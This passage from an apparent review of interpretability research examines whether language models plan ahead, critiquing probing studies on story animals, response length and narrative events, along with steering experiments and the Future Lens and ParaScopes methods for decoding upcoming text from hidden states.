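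This U shape could also result from how the probe was trained. Its training examples came from the end of the prompt and from points several tokens before the animal, which are roughly the two ends of the U. Probes tend to do worse on hidden states that differ from their training examples, so accuracy could drop in the middle even if the model represented the animal equally well throughout. Training a separate probe for each position would help distinguish these explanations.

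### Can the prompt give the animal away?

Dong and colleagues say that a model exhibits "response planning" if a probe makes non-trivial predictions about its response. This definition concerns what information a probe can extract, and it is easy to satisfy under greedy decoding, because the prompt then determines the story's animal and any clue in the prompt can help a probe predict it.

Suppose equal numbers of openings are set at a pond, in a forest, on a farm and in a kitchen. Each setting has a different typical animal, which the model picks 55 per cent of the time, and it picks each of the other three animals 15 per cent of the time. A probe that detects only the setting can then predict the animal with 55 per cent accuracy, more than twice the baseline of 25 per cent. The hidden states will almost certainly encode the setting, because the model needs it to continue the story. The model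 could still not choose the animal until it has written "a chatty".

Dong and colleagues report no text-only predictor, and compare their probes only with chance and with the models' own predictions. A simple substitute would be to predict Llama's animals from Mistral's hidden states over the same openings. Mistral's hidden states cannot contain a decision that Llama made, so if they predicted Llama's animals as well as Llama's own hidden states do, the probe would need only what another competent model gets from the opening.

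Greedy decoding can also make a probe look worse than it should. Dong and colleagues treat the greedy response as the model's most probable output, but choosing the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable animal. Suppose a model starts with "As" 40 per cent of the time, "Suddenly" 30 per cent and "Just" 30 per cent. It always introduces a parrot after "As" and a dog after the other two. Greedy decoding gives a parrot, although 60 per cent of sampled sentences would have a dog. A probe that recovered these odds perfectly from the hidden state and predicted "dog" would be marked wrong.

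The researchers suggest sampling about ten responses and using their average as the label, or training the probe to predict the whole distribution of outcomes. The second option suits animals better, because categories like parrot and dog can't be averaged. It would also show whether a probe can distinguish an opening that nearly always leads to a parrot from one where a parrot is only slightly more likely than the next animal.

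### How far the authors' replies go

Dong and colleagues recognized that a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to planning. For example, if a model answers yes-or-no questions in French or English, a probe could tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting the language. They therefore require that the property can't be inferred from the very next token. In the multiple-choice task, they had the model explain itself before answering, and in the story task, they excluded animals that appeared in the first two words.

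This deals with a shortcut through the first token, but the pond in the prompt may also shape the whole first clause of the continuation. A representation of how the sentence will start could then help predict the animal even if no single token does.

The transfer between story collections is better evidence, because a probe that relied on names or phrasings peculiar to TinyStories should have failed on ROCStories. But a pond makes a frog more likely in both collections, and a model that tends to put squirrels in parks will probably do so in both. Transfer makes it more likely that the probe found a general relation between openings and animals, which a good text-only predictor would also learn.

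Using a small probe reduces a different risk, that the probe does the task itself, because a probe with only 32 numbers in its middle layer can't do much calculation. But it still has many weights. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so W₁ alone has 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 weights. Recognising a pond also takes very little calculation once the model has represented it, so even a small probe could do it.

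Dong and colleagues also think the signal comes from learned computation and not from simple statistical correlations, because it emerges through successive layers and not from the initial embeddings alone. But every story prompt for a given model ends with the same wording, so the hidden state at the last position is identical for all prompts before the first layer, and no probe on prompt-end examples could beat chance there. Any information about the opening, including the pond, can only reach that position through later layers. The late peak is more interesting, since one might expect a probe to detect the setting alone in earlier layers. The peak would be consistent with the model starting to work out a suitable animal, but also with it preparing the first words of its sentence.

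### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way in 2019 to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They were concerned with probes that predict properties such as a word's part of speech. Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only do well by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two scores,

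selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task,

is large if the probe does well on the real property and badly on the random one. If it learns both easily, a high score on the real task proves little about the hidden states.

For the animal stories, a researcher could randomly assign an animal to each first name in the openings. Lily might always get "fox" and Ben "duck", whatever the model actually writes. If a probe scored 60 per cent on the real animals and 55 per cent on the assigned ones, it could clearly learn arbitrary pairings of words and animals, and its score on the real animals might come from learning such pairings. A control score of 30 per cent would make that explanation less likely.

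Just shuffling the animals among the prompts would not show whether the probe is too simple to memorise words. Shuffling leaves no rule that carries over to new prompts, so even an enormous probe that memorised all its training examples would score about 25 per cent on the test set. The shuffle is still useful as a check on the data, because a higher score would point to a leak.

Dong and colleagues report neither a control task nor a text-only predictor. Their experiment with probe sizes partly serves the purpose of a control task, since a smaller probe can memorize less. But a control task can't replace the text-only predictor, because even a perfectly selective probe could read the pond from the hidden state and answer "frog".

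### Response length as a stricter test

Length is easier to study than animals because every response has a length and researchers don't have to choose four categories. For conversational prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the true length was 0.80–0.85 for the four fine-tuned models and 0.41–0.64 for base models, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. On prompts from another collection, it fell to 0.47–0.64 for the fine-tuned models and 0.23–0.35 for base models, so part of what the probes had learned was specific to the first collection.

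Dong and colleagues also asked the models, in separate runs, to predict the length of their own responses and the animals in their own stories. The base models did about as badly as random guessing or worse. The fine-tuned models did only slightly better, and far worse than the probes. The researchers take this as a sign that models encode more about their plans than they can express. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on many labelled responses from the same model, while the model predicting its own response had at most a few examples. It would again be fairer to compare the probe with a text-only predictor trained on the same data.

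*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) compared its probes with a text-only predictor. The probes were linear, which made them less able to compute the answer themselves, and the responses were sampled rather than decoded greedily. In the most thorough comparison, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved school maths problems, and the probe predicted the length of each solution from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The text-only predictor was a linear regression on prompt length and word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily.

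| Prediction of solution length | Mean error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same typical length for every problem | 58.7 |
| Text-only predictor | 50.5 |
| Linear probe at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other solutions to the same problem | 34.8 |

The last row estimates how much error remains because sampling makes the length vary, based on resampling each problem ten times. The text-only predictor covers about a third of the distance from the first row to the last, and the probe covers about two thirds. The hidden state therefore provided information that word counts did not. It is less clear how much the model had worked out, because word counts don't measure how many steps a maths problem needs, and a stronger text-only predictor might close much of the gap.

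Merzouk and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the number of tokens remaining at every point of a solution. Its mean error was 34.5 tokens, compared with 66.5 or 67.6 when the training labels were shuffled, depending on the shuffling method, and 70.2 for a constant guess. The probe's accuracy therefore depended on training with each hidden state matched to its true label. But this is the shuffling test described above, which does little to show what the probe could memorise.

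Because this probe was trained on every position, it avoids the weakness in the U-shaped result. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, it beat a simple countdown from the estimate made at the end of the prompt by more than one token. The hidden states seem to carry an updated estimate as the model writes.

In a smaller Qwen model, the probe's prediction of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", as reasoning models often do before correcting themselves. At comparable positions without a "Wait", it fell by about 1 token. Merzouk and colleagues point out that the probe may simply have learned that long passages tend to follow "Wait", so the rise doesn't establish that the model had just decided to do more work.

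Probes often failed to transfer to other datasets. Those trained on ordinary-language datasets beat a constant guess on another dataset in 29 of 44 cases, and those trained on artificial counting tasks did so in 2 of 28. The transfer between the two story collections is therefore somewhat more impressive than it looks, although those collections are much more alike than maths problems and trivia questions are.

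### Newer models and causal tests

The models in the animal study date from 2023 and 2024, and even the largest are well behind current ones. Merzouk and colleagues repeated their maths test on Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model with 32 billion parameters. At the end of the prompt, the probe's error was 0.71 times that of a constant guess, almost the same as the 0.72 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Over the whole solution, the ratio was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.52 for Llama. The larger model's hidden states were more informative during writing, but not noticeably so beforehand. This is only one comparison between two model families, the larger model's probes were trained only once, and the test concerned length rather than characters.

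Dong and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the representations influence what the model writes. Maar and colleagues later showed that steering can change a model's rhymes. Merzouk and colleagues steered the length of Llama 3.1's solutions by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states at layer 24 throughout each solution. The average solution had 227 tokens without steering, 155 when steered in one direction, and 283 when steered equally strongly in the other.

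The researchers did not compare this with pushes in random directions, so the effect may not be specific to the direction the probe found. The model may also never use this direction unless it is pushed. To test that, they would have to remove or replace the model's natural activity along the direction and see whether the length changes. For this reason, they avoid the word "plan" for their own results.

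## Predicting a story's next events

The animal in Dong and colleagues' experiment appears within a sentence, but a longer story contains many events, such as a quarrel, a discovery or a fire. A model that planned its stories would presumably represent something about these events well before writing them. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in 2,000 complete stories. Their study includes text-only predictors and a steering experiment, which the animal study lacks.

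The stories came from four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters: OLMo 3.1, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2. Each model wrote 500 stories from the same prompt, "Write a long story". The researchers switched off the thinking modes of Qwen and Gemma so that neither could work out a plot in a reasoning trace first. They sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and kept only finished stories of 500 to 4,000 tokens.

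Using the same prompt for every story rules out hints from the opening, such as the pond in the animal stories. But it also makes a given model's hidden states at the end of the prompt identical for all its stories, so the experiment can't show whether the model settles anything about a story before the first word. It tests whether the model has worked out something about what comes next once it is partway through a story.

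### Turning stories into events

Since every plot is different, the researchers needed labels that would fit any story. They gave each complete story to gpt-6-sol, a proprietary language model, and asked it to mark the main events, meaning passages that establish a significant new state of affairs. Descriptions, minor actions and intermediate steps do not count. The model then gave each event at least one of three labels:

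- *Internal*: a change within a character, such as a realisation or a decision.
- *Social*: a change between characters, such as a new alliance, a quarrel or a loss of status.
- *World-state*: a change in the world of the story, such as an injury, a journey or a change of ownership.

A made-up story shows how this works.

| Passage | Label |
|---|---|
| Tom ran his late aunt's bakery. | None |
| One morning he read in an old letter that she had meant to leave it to his cousin Ruth. | Event 1: Internal |
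| He put the letter in his pocket and swept the floor. | None (minor actions) |
| That evening he showed it to Ruth, and they agreed to run the bakery as partners. | Event 2: Social |
| In January a fire destroyed the ovens. | Event 3: World-state |
| Ruth decided to go back to teaching and gave Tom her half of the business. | Event 4: Internal, Social and World-state |

At the end of event 1, a probe uses the hidden state to predict separately whether event 2 will be Internal, Social and World-state. The correct answers are no, yes and no. Jung and colleagues count the horizon h in events, so event 2 is at h = 1, event 3 at h = 2 and event 4 at h = 3. The story has no fifth event, so this point contributes no data at h = 4.

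The 2,000 stories contained 23,355 events, or nearly 12 per story. Of these, 54.5 per cent were Internal, 25.8 per cent Social and 58.1 per cent World-state, and more than a third had more than one label. The average gap between the end of one event and the start of the next was 344 characters, or about 60 words. A probe that detected only the next token would therefore seldom detect the next event directly.

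These labels involve judgement. For example, another annotator might also mark event 2 as Internal, because an agreement is a kind of decision. To check the labels, three people read 30 of OLMo's stories and judged 270 passages that the labelling model had marked as events, mixed with 138 that it had not. A majority accepted 91.9 per cent of the marked passages as events, along with 4.9 per cent of the unmarked descriptions and 28.6 per cent of the unmarked actions and small changes. The labelling model therefore misses some events that readers would count, so the event it treats as next may be the second one for a reader.

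The researchers measured agreement on the three labels with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the 175 events that all three people accepted, kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.63 for Internal, 0.76 for Social and 0.85 for World-state. Agreement among the three people, on a related measure, was only 0.55 to 0.59. The model's labels are therefore about as good as a human reader's, at least for OLMo, but an imperfect label puts a limit on how well any predictor can score.

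### Average precision

For each model, Jung and colleagues used 300 stories to train the probes, 100 to choose settings and 100 for testing. Each probe is a logistic regression, which computes

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the hidden state at the last token of an event, w and b are learned, and q is the estimated probability that the future event has a given label. This is a simpler probe than the small neural networks in the animal study. The best layers were in the middle of the models, or somewhat earlier: layer 22 of 64 in OLMo, 20 of 64 in Qwen, 36 of 60 in Gemma and 21 of 40 in Mistral.

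Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Only 19 per cent of Qwen's events are Social, so a probe that always answers "not Social" would be right 81 per cent of the time. The researchers used *average precision* instead. They ranked all the test points by the probe's score for a label and moved a cut-off down the list. At each cut-off i, precision Pᵢ is the share of points above it that really have the label, and recall Rᵢ is the share of all points with the label that are above it. Then

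average precision = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) · Pᵢ.

For example, suppose there are five points, each from a different story, and two of the points come before a Social event. If the probe ranks those two first and third, precision is 1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third. Each of the two points adds half of the recall, so the average precision is ½ · 1 + ½ · 2/3 ≈ 0.83. A perfect ranking would score 1.

A constant guess gives all five points the same score, so the only possible cut-off includes all of them. Recall jumps from 0 to 1 and precision is 2/5, so the average precision is 0.4, which is the frequency of Social events among the five points. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that the baseline for this kind of measure always moves with the share of positive cases. Qwen's probe scored 0.400 for Social at the next event, more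 than double the baseline of 0.186, which was the frequency of Social events there.

Jung and colleagues weighted every story equally, so that stories with many events would not dominate, and averaged the scores for the three labels. At the next event, the average score, with its gain over frequency in parentheses, was 0.701 (0.229) for OLMo, 0.643 (0.213) for Qwen, 0.754 (0.282) for Gemma and 0.656 (0.190) for Mistral. All three labels contributed to the gain in every model.

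### How many events ahead

The probes also beat the baseline at predicting events further ahead. For OLMo, the gain fell from 0.229 for the next event to 0.141 two events ahead, 0.120 at three, 0.094 at four and 0.074 at five. After a correction for testing many distances, the gains were statistically significant at one to five events ahead for OLMo, one to seven and at nine for Qwen, one to nine for Gemma, and one to four and at six for Mistral.

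The furthest horizon with a significant gain doesn't show how far ahead a model can anticipate events, because too few stories are long enough to test the longest horizons well. Only a story with at least ten events can contribute a prediction nine events ahead, and only from its early part. Gemma's test set had 100 stories for predicting the next event, 94 for nine events ahead, and 5 for seventeen events ahead. At each model's longest horizon, between 5 and 12 stories were left, too few to tell a small gain from none.

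Some decline with distance is also unavoidable in sampled stories, because the random draws between the probe and the event tend to limit how well any probe could predict the event. Sampling many continuations of each prefix would show how much of the decline comes from this randomness, but Jung and colleagues used only one per prefix. They note that a single continuation can't establish how the model represents the alternatives.

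### What the text gives away

As in the animal study, clues in the text may explain part of the gain over the frequency baseline. To check this, the researchers trained the same kind of logistic regression classifiers on the text of the same stories, up to the same point.

The researchers embedded the text with gemini-embedding-2, a general-purpose model that converts a passage into a list of 3,072 numbers reflecting its content. The hidden-state probe had to outperform two text-only predictors that used these embeddings. One received an embedding of the whole prefix. The other received an average of separate embeddings for each chunk of the story between event ends.

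At the next event, it did so in all four models. For OLMo, the label frequencies scored 0.472, the better text-only predictor 0.611 and the hidden-state probe 0.701. The text therefore recovered

(0.611 − 0.472) / (0.701 − 0.472) = 0.139 / 0.229 ≈ 61 per cent

of the probe's gain. The same calculation for the other models gives between 57 and 81 per cent.

| Model | Frequency | Better text-only predictor | Hidden-state probe | Share of gain recovered from text |
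|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 61% |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 81% |
| Gemma | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 71% |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 | 57% |

A predictor given only the number of sentences and tokens written so far recovered between 25 and 42 per cent of the gain. The kind of event that comes next evidently depends on how far the story has got, so a probe can do fairly well by detecting that the story is nearly over.

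For OLMo, Qwen and Mistral, embedding just the last three sentences worked better than either of the main text-only predictors. Using this method would raise the share recovered from text to 66 per cent for OLMo, 84 per cent for Qwen and 65 per cent for Mistral. The hidden-state probes still scored higher, by 0.079, 0.034 and 0.066 respectively. The choice of passage made enough difference to suggest that a better text-only predictor could reduce the probes' advantage further. Jung and colleagues say that stronger text-only predictors remain to be tested.

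As with Llama's and Mistral's animals, another model's hidden states would be one candidate. If Qwen's hidden states while reading OLMo's stories predicted the next events as well as OLMo's own, the advantage would come from reading the story well.

### Beyond the next event

From the second event onwards, the hidden-state probe did not significantly beat both text-only predictors in any model at any horizon. The table below shows the probe's score minus the better text-only predictor's score.

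| Model | Next event | Two ahead | Three ahead | Four ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | +0.090 | +0.027 | +0.027 | +0.026 |
| Qwen | +0.041 | +0.016 | +0.008 | −0.017 |
| Gemma | +0.081 | +0.012 | −0.014 | −0.022 |
| Mistral | +0.081 | +0.008 | −0.014 | −0.019 |

For Gemma and Mistral, the hidden state's advantage has disappeared by the third event. Five events ahead in Mistral, the better text-only predictor outscored the hidden state by 0.057. The result for OLMo is less clear. The advantage stays close to 0.027 from two to four events ahead, but the uncertainty is about as large, and the researchers applied a strict correction for 120 tests. A larger set of stories might confirm a small advantage for OLMo.

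These results are evidence against the strong claim that the hidden state at the end of an event contains a detailed outline of the next several events that a reader could not infer. A probe with access to such an outline should have predicted later events better than was possible from the text alone. But the models might still represent something beyond the next event. Each probe reads one layer at one position, and the researchers chose a single layer for all horizons. Information about a later event might be stored at an earlier token, where the model can retrieve it through attention when needed. It might also be in a form that a linear probe can't read, or be more specific than the three labels. For example, a model could represent that Ruth will leave the bakery without making the label "Social" much easier to predict.

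Either the text or the hidden state computed from it can give better predictions, which may seem odd. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the bound on information to argue that a model's internal representations of a sentence can't reveal more about its grammar than the sentence itself, and they doubted whether probing for such properties is well founded. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that total information is the wrong measure. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain version, but the plain version is far more useful to someone without the key. On this view, OLMo's advantage of 0.090 means that its hidden states make information about the next event easier for a linear classifier to use than the embeddings do.

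Hewitt and colleagues also showed why comparing two separate scores can miss something. Their alternative, *conditional probing*, gives one classifier the baseline alone and another classifier the baseline together with the hidden state. It then measures

score(text and hidden state) − score(text alone).

The embedding and the hidden state could score equally even though each contains information the other lacks. Three events ahead, for example, the embedding might better predict which stories will end in a fire, and the hidden state might better predict which partnerships will break up. A classifier given both would then do better than one given the text alone. Jung and colleagues did not run this test, so the hidden state may contain some information that the text-only predictors missed, even from the second event onwards, where the scores tied.

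*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also found a short range, in the written reasoning that models produce for maths and logic problems. It used probes to predict each of the next eight tokens from a hidden state. For the next two tokens, the right token was among the probes' top five predictions more than half the time, but predicting further ahead worked only on tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. Two tokens is much shorter than one event, which takes up about 130 tokens of an OLMo story. But the kind of event is also much less specific than its exact wording, so a model could roughly represent the event long before the words are predictable.

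### Results at different points in a story

A model might look ahead more at some points in a story than at others, such as just before a climax. To check for this, Jung and colleagues grouped the predictions by position in the story as well as by horizon. For example, one group contained predictions made at the end of the third event about the fifth, and another contained predictions made at the end of the sixth about the seventh.

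Hidden states significantly beat the frequency baseline in 18 of 110 groups for OLMo, 7 of 189 for Qwen, 19 of 204 for Gemma and 14 of 147 for Mistral. The tests could have missed many groups where prediction worked, because each group has at most 100 predictions (at most one per story) and the correction for so many tests is strict. The counts are also hard to compare across models because the models have different numbers of groups.

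The comparison with text at each position could not have produced a significant result. The researchers estimated each p-value from 10,000 random resamplings, so the smallest possible value was 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The correction for running 1,300 tests required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/1,300, or about 0.00004. The researchers report this limitation and treat the comparison as descriptive. It is therefore still unknown whether a model's advantage over the text grows at particular points in a story.

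### Steering towards social events

To find out whether what the probes had read could influence a story, Jung and colleagues steered OLMo towards and away from Social events. The method adapts *RAPTOR* (2026), which trains a regularised logistic probe and adds its direction to a model's hidden states. They took the probe for a Social next event and converted its weights w into a direction of length 1,

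v = (w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖,

where σ contains the normal spread of each number in the hidden state, and the division is number by number. The conversion is necessary because the probe was trained on rescaled hidden states.

They then added a multiple of v to OLMo's hidden state at layer 27, at the last token of the prompt and every token of the story. They used strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, where 1 is one standard deviation of the hidden states along v, measured at the end of the first event in 300 training stories. For each strength, OLMo wrote 100 stories pushed towards Social events, 100 pushed away from them, 100 pushed in a random direction, and 100 without steering. The labelling model then marked the events with no information about whether or how each story had been steered.

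At the two highest strengths, the average share of Social events moved clearly in both intended directions.

| Strength | No steering | Towards Social | Away from Social | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39.5% | 56.6% | 15.1% | 32.9% |
| 32 | 41.0% | 67.1% | 8.3% | 33.2% |

Compared with no steering, these are shifts of +17.1 and −24.4 percentage points at strength 16, and +26.1 and −32.7 at strength 32. The random push also reduced the share of Social events, by 6.6 points at strength 16 and 7.8 at strength 32, so disturbing the model has some effect on its own. Compared with the random push, the shifts were +23.7 and −17.8 at strength 16, and +33.9 and −24.9 at strength 32. Jung and colleagues gave the random push the same length as the Social push. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of steering for empathy in counselling replies, scaled each direction by its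 own spread, which gave the empathy directions a larger push than the random one. Jung and colleagues avoided that problem, but they used only one random direction, and others might have had different effects.

The weaker pushes are better evidence of how OLMo writes normally, because hidden states rarely lie many standard deviations from their average, and strengths of 16 and 32 probably take the model well outside its usual range. Strengths of 1 and 2 are closer to ordinary variation, and they changed the share of Social events by at most 2.4 points, which was not significant. At strength 4, the shifts were +5.9 and −5.6 points and just missed significance. If OLMo normally relied on this direction to determine how social its next events will be, one might expect a moderate push at every token to have a larger effect. The estimates are uncertain enough, though, that an effect of a few points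 is still possible.

The researchers chose OLMo for this experiment because it responded well in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, and they reused the pilot's 30 random seeds among the 100. This could make the effect look larger than it is. But if the reused seeds scored about the same as before, the other 70 must have shifted by about +19 and −24 points at strength 16, so the pilot stories alone would not explain the result.

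### Side effects and lower quality

At strength 16, steering towards Social events also reduced the share of Internal events by 7.0 points and that of World-state events by 9.8 points. Steering away from Social events raised the share of Internal events by 11.6 points. An event can have several labels, so an increase in one label does not necessarily reduce the others. The direction seems to change the general character of a story, perhaps by replacing solitary discoveries and accidents with conversations and quarrels.

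The Social share rose partly because the stories had fewer other events. At strength 16, the average number of Social events per story rose from 3.6 to 4.6, while the number of events without a Social label fell from 5.5 to 3.6. At strength 32, Social events rose by about the same amount, from 3.7 to 4.8, but the others fell much further, from 5.5 to 1.8.

Steering also lowered the quality of some stories. Of 100 stories steered towards Social events at strength 32, 8 had disruptive repetition, 7 had no main events, and the labelling model judged 5 incoherent. These groups may overlap. Steering towards Social events at strength 16 caused none of these problems, so the shift of 17 points is the more convincing result. Steering away from Social events at strength 16 produced 3 incoherent stories and 4 without events. The researchers scored a story without events as zero per cent Social, which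 slightly exaggerates the effect of steering away and understates the effect of steering towards. No human readers checked the labels on the steered stories.

### Why steering failed in Gemma

Gemma had the best probe score of the four models for the next event, and its Social probe was almost as good as OLMo's. In the pilot, steering strengths of up to 4 had no reliable effect on its stories. At strength 8, steering in either direction reduced the share of Social events, and the labelling model judged 22 of 30 stories incoherent in one direction and 29 of 30 in the other. At 16 and 32, every steered story was incoherent and none had any events. All of these stories therefore scored zero for Social events, so the measured decrease was the same in both directions.

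Pushes of the same length in random directions left Gemma's stories coherent. The Social direction therefore affects something Gemma's writing depends on, but pushing along it didn't give usable control. The researchers may have skipped a workable strength between 4 and 8, or a different layer may have worked better.

The way they built the direction may also explain the poor result. A probe is trained only to separate two classes, and the direction that does this best may not be the one the model uses. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a linear probe on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters distinguished perfectly between two kinds of section heading. Steering along the probe's direction was meant to stop the model from using tools, but average tool use was still 1.235. Steering along the difference between the two classes' average hidden states lowered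 it to 0.235. Maar and colleagues built their rhyme directions from such averages, and the same method might have worked better in Gemma. In *Detection != Reliable Control*, directions that were easy to decode also shifted empathy scores only partially at best.

### Why a constant push does not locate a plan

The push changed OLMo's stories, so hidden states along this direction can affect which events occur. But the researchers applied the push at every token, including the tokens of the Social events, so the effect could come from local choices, as with the push towards the niece in the detective story. If the direction makes OLMo slightly more likely to bring in a second character or begin a line of dialogue, more of its events will be Social, even if the model represents none of them in advance.

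This explanation is plausible because the state of a scene helps predict what follows. When Tom and Ruth are already talking, the next event is more likely to be Social than when Tom is alone with the letter. The probe may have found a direction for "two characters are interacting", which is useful both for the present sentence and for predicting the next event. Wu and colleagues would call this a breadcrumb. Comparing the probe's direction with one for the *current* event would help test this. If pushing along the direction for current Social events had the same effect, the effect would not depend on training the probe to predict the future.

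To locate a plan, researchers need to intervene briefly. They could change the hidden state only at the end of event 1, leave the roughly 60 words before event 2 unsteered, and see whether event 2 changes. If it does, they would then check whether those 60 words prepare for the new event or already contain a conversation that makes a Social event likely. *Where's the Plan?* uses similar localised patching on rhymes. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their steering doesn't show that a hidden state at a particular event boundary determines the next event, or that the steering direction plays this role when OLMo writes normally.

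### Components linked to storytelling

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also intervened inside models that write stories, but they studied how a model represents *narrativity*, the degree to which a text is a narrative. They scored narrativity from 1 to 5 by averaging the scores for three qualities: characters who experience and respond to events, a clear sequence of events, and a vivid world. In GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they looked for components whose average activity rose with a text's narrativity, then switched them off.

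The clearest results came from removing features. Without the selected features, the models were worse at predicting the next token, especially in highly narrative texts. Removing the same number of random features did not produce this pattern. Gemma and Llama also wrote less narrative text when asked for stories. Gemma's score for characters fell by 1.86 points, compared with 0.36 when random features were removed. In one example, Llama was asked for a story about repairing a bicycle and gave general repair advice instead. The models were also worse at choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story. In English, removing the selected features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random features did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more.

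These experiments show that some components help models produce narrative text, but don't test lookahead. Liu and colleagues averaged each component's activity over a whole text and compared that average with a score for the text. A component could do well in this comparison by responding to a character's actions as they happen, and many of the features seem to respond to punctuation at the ends of sentences. The story-ending task doesn't require the model to anticipate an ending either, because the model only has to compare endings someone else wrote. A test of lookahead would have to use activity at one point in a story to predict something that happens later, such as whether Ruth will leave the bakery.

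## Reading the next paragraph from a single point in the text

A probe can predict only the labels that researchers trained it on. Jung and colleagues' probes could estimate whether Tom and Ruth's next event would be Social, but not whether the two would become partners or fall out. Other researchers have tried to turn a hidden state into the text that comes after it, so they don't have to choose labels in advance.

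### Future Lens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried this over a few tokens with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers asked whether the hidden state at "in", just before the model writes "New", also encodes "York" and "City".

One of their methods trains a linear map to predict a later token from that hidden state alone. Another, activation patching, takes the hidden state from "in", substitutes it for the one at the end of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and lets GPT-J continue from there. Patching worked best when the unrelated prompt was a "soft prompt", ten vectors that the researchers had trained to bring out the hidden state's information about later tokens.

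At the best layer, the soft prompt recovered the token after next in more than 48 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline built from counts of which tokens follow which. The middle layers gave the best results, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer. For names of several tokens, accuracy was 44, 42 and 37 per cent for the second, third and fourth tokens ahead.

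These figures probably overstate what one hidden state contains. According to the paper's equations, the run with the transplanted state also receives the real tokens before the one it has to predict, so its input includes "New" when it predicts "York" and "New York" when it predicts "City". The linear maps didn't receive these tokens, and in the middle of the model they were about half as accurate after ordinary lower-case words (21 to 26 per cent, compared with 52). Pal and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's own weights can extract information that a linear map can't, but the extra tokens may explain part of the difference. Running the soft prompt with the real tokens and no transplanted state would show how much. The test also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

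### Decoding a whole paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried the same thing for paragraphs. They count a model as planning at a given scale if researchers can decode information about content at that scale before the model writes it. This is the second of the four claims about the detective story, so even a clear success would not show whether the model uses the information.

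Researchers examined the paragraph break, which a model writes either as its own token or in one token with the preceding full stop. At that point, the model has finished one paragraph and not started the next. To stay on topic, it presumably needs some representation of what comes next, and the hidden state at the break is a natural place to look for it.

The texts came from the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a small model even when the study appeared. Another model turned educational web pages into writing prompts, each specifying a type of text, a title, a vague list of topics and a length. Llama then wrote up to a million texts, with about 10 million paragraphs in total, at a temperature of 0.3. The published examples are health advice, press releases and essays, not stories.

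The first decoder, the Continuation ParaScope, needs no training. The researchers start a new run whose prompt contains only a start marker and a paragraph break. In every layer, they replace the hidden states at that break with those from the original text. Llama then writes up to 128 tokens. It has no access to the original prompt or the earlier paragraphs, so if it writes about migraines again, the subject probably came from the copied states.

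The second decoder uses SONAR, a text autoencoder. SONAR's encoder compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers, and its decoder turns such a list back into nearly the same passage. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map on 100,000 examples to predict the SONAR numbers of the next paragraph from Llama's activity at the break. If r is that activity in the last 12 of the 28 layers, then

ê = W·r + b, decoded paragraph = D(ê),

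where W and b are learned and D is SONAR's decoder. The map is linear, but it has tens of millions of weights.

### How close the decoded paragraphs come

The researchers compared the decoded paragraphs with several baselines. The lowest was the text Llama writes after a blank paragraph break. The highest was regeneration, in which Llama gets the whole original text up to the break and writes the next paragraph again. The researchers also used intermediate baselines they call "cheat" baselines, in which Llama gets the blank prompt and the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph, then continues from there. They left out paragraphs where those tokens made up more than half of the text.

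An embedding model measured how similar each result was to the original paragraph, with 1 as the maximum.

| Source of the paragraph | Mean similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Continuation from transplanted states | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt and five real tokens | 0.50 |
| SONAR decoder | 0.55 |
| Regeneration from the full text | 0.82 |
| Original passed through SONAR and back | 0.94 |

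Both decoders therefore perform roughly as well as Llama does when it sees five real tokens. This doesn't mean the hidden state encodes the next five tokens, because knowing the topic may be enough to do as well. One example paragraph opens with "Understanding your migraine triggers", and anyone who sees those words can write a passable paragraph of advice about migraines. With about 20 real tokens, Llama already comes as close to the original as it does with 100.

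A language model, GPT-4o-mini, also judged the subject and the details separately.

| Judged match with the original | Transplanted states | SONAR decoder | Real tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related subject or closer | 43% | 76% | 51% (ten tokens) |
| At least basic shared details | 52% | 57% | 55% (five tokens) |
| Shared details with some supporting facts | 15% | 3% | 17% (five tokens) |

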